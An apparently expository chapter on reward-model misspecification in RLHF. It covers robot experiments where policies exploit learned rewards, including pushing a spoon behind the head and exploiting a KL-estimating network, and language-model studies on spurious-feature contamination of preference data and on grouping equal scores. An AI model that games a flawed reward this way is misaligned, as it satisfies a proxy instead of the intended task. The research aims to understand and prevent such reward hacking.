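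A simplified version of the feeding task shows how such a reward can pass a test. Let s be the spoon's position on a line through the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward is −|s| and the learned reward is s. Both rank any two positions in front of the face the same way. If 98% of recorded positions are in front, then both positions are in front in about 96% of random pairs, so the learned reward ranks at least 96% of pairs correctly. But the policy that maximises the learned reward moves the spoon as far behind the head as the arm can reach.

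Test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test movements came from the same mixture of expert and random actions as the training movements. Optimisation then took the policy to states that this mixture rarely reached. This is the coverage problem again, except that optimisation pushes the policy towards the comparisons that the data leave undetermined.

In the reaching task, eight of the reward model's 13 inputs did not affect the true reward. Removing all eight greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number put back. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the position difference, which the reward model needs.

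**Noisy labels.** Tien and colleagues randomly flipped 10% of the labels, drew labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, gave less weight to the early part of a movement, and skipped pairs in which both movements were bad. These changes made policies much worse, while test accuracy stayed high. With Bradley-Terry labels or skipped pairs, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had been trained on less data. The Bradley-Terry result is striking because fewer than 3% of those labels differed from the true ranking, and the noise was exactly the kind the loss assumes.

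Measuring the distance between learned and true rewards directly gave a similar result. Over the training states in the feeding task, the reward trained on Bradley-Terry labels was closer to the true reward than the one trained on perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). But it was further from the true reward over the states that policies visited (0.164 against 0.130).

In another feeding experiment, the success rate fell from 0.973 to 0.040 when the reward model could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so only the reward model needed the missing information.

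The scratching reward depended on a complex feature that combined contact, movement and force. The reward model received all the measurements it needed, but did not learn to use them in that form. More data, a larger network, perfect labels and removing irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. Adding one input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched the itch improved the policy greatly.

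Tien and colleagues tried two remedies, and both failed. They penalised the policy for moving away from the training states, using a separate network to estimate the KL divergence, but the policy learned to exploit that network's errors too. (A language model's KL penalty is harder to exploit because it uses the known probabilities of the starting policy.) They also collected new comparisons from the latest policy over 50 rounds, but success stayed low.

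The failure didn't occur in every case. In a running task whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the reward model learned from the largest dataset scored the policy trained on the true reward well above the policy optimised against the model itself. The experiments used small networks and simulated raters, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current language models.

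### Accuracy and policy quality in language models

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap for language models. They trained four kinds of reward model on mathematical solutions, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and then used each one to train a policy. The table gives the accuracy of the reward models on pairs of solutions and the accuracy of the policies' final answers, for problems from the training sources and from elsewhere.

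| Reward model | Reward model, same sources | Policy, same sources | Reward model, other sources | Policy, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 66.9% | – | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

InfoRM's accuracy was within two points of the standard reward model's, but the policy trained against it did 20 points worse on familiar sources and 33 points worse on others. During training, InfoRM's predicted reward diverged sharply from the share of correct answers. GoalRM was slightly less accurate than the standard model on other sources, yet its policy did better by more than five points. These results show that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies that perform differently, but four reward models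 on one type of task can't establish a general relationship between accuracy and policy performance.

Part of the reason is that accuracy depends only on the order of two scores, while the best policy also depends on the gap between them. Doubling every reward leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

CausalRM is Yang and colleagues' own method. It splits the language model's hidden state h into a part z_c, which the score head receives, and a part z_n, which it does not. The training loss is

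$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(z_c) \;-\; \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(z_n) \;+\; \lambda_2\,\|h-\hat h\|^2 \;+\; \text{limits on the information in } z_c \text{ and } z_n$$

The first term is the usual preference loss. The second uses an adversary, a separate head trained to predict preferences from z_n. The encoder is trained to make the adversary fail, which should remove from z_n anything that helps predict preferences. The third term requires the two parts together to reproduce the hidden state as ĥ, so that the encoder can't discard information. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term.

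To test the method, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in Anthropic's comparisons. They added it at random to 30% of all test responses. Compared with models trained on clean data, the standard model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on Anthropic's test pairs and CausalRM lost 1.7.

"Causal" is too strong a word for what this loss can do. When only one response in an altered training pair had the phrase, that response was the chosen one 94% of the time. The phrase therefore predicts the label, so a method that moves everything predictive into z_c should move the phrase there too. The phrase may have had less influence because the method limits the information in z_c.

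### Giving equally good responses the same score

A reward model can also err by giving different scores to equally good responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models, including two Skywork models, on questions with several right answers. The models scored a right answer clearly above a wrong one 93% to 99% of the time. But they scored equally good answers within a tenth of the spread of scores for that prompt only 35% to 45% of the time.

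One prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The older Skywork model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Even at β = 1, with a gap of 18, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of answering Djokovic rather than Farah by about 66 million. Preferring one right answer to another does little harm here, but a policy can learn whatever style or habit such gaps reflect and apply it to every prompt.

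Merging the scores of equally good responses is a useful application of the within-cell result. If two responses get the same reward, there is no incentive to change their relative probability, so training stops optimising for the difference between them.

Viswanathan and colleagues do this without retraining the reward model. They score each response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the network's units, which gives a rough estimate s of the uncertainty in each score. For two responses with mean scores μ₁ and μ₂, the probability that their rewards lie within Δ of each other is

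$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta-(\mu_1-\mu_2)}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-\Delta-(\mu_1-\mu_2)}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. The method groups responses so that this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair in a group, then replaces each score with the rank of its group. For the Skywork models, Δ is 10 and the threshold is 80%. If both uncertainties are 3, two responses with scores 5 apart have an 88% probability and can share a group, while two with scores 8 apart have 68% and cannot.

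In a controlled test, 80% of the training pairs rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores hedged increasingly and became worse at following instructions. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and did not get worse at following instructions.

Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the four existing reward models, with two penalty strengths and three tests of the resulting policies. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they count no significant losses. That count is generous, because each result averages only three runs. With the newer Skywork model and the stronger penalty, grouping lowered accuracy on the MATH problems from 51.6% to 33.4% after one run collapsed, and the drop counts as insignificant only because the runs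 differed so much. With ArmoRM and the same penalty, grouping raised accuracy from 20.8% to 45.1%, but the language model had scored 47.2% before this training, so grouping mostly prevented damage.

The method treats responses with close scores as equal, so it also groups responses that differ in quality if the reward model barely separates them. It raised the share of equally good answers with nearly equal scores from 42% to 53% on the older Skywork model and from 41% to 79% on another model, GRM. But it lowered the share of right answers scored clearly above wrong ones, from 99% to 97% on Skywork and from 97% to 83% on GRM. A right answer and its one-word wrong variant with scores of 4.48 and 4.47 would almost certainly end up in the same group, and training a policy on the groups would not favour the right one.
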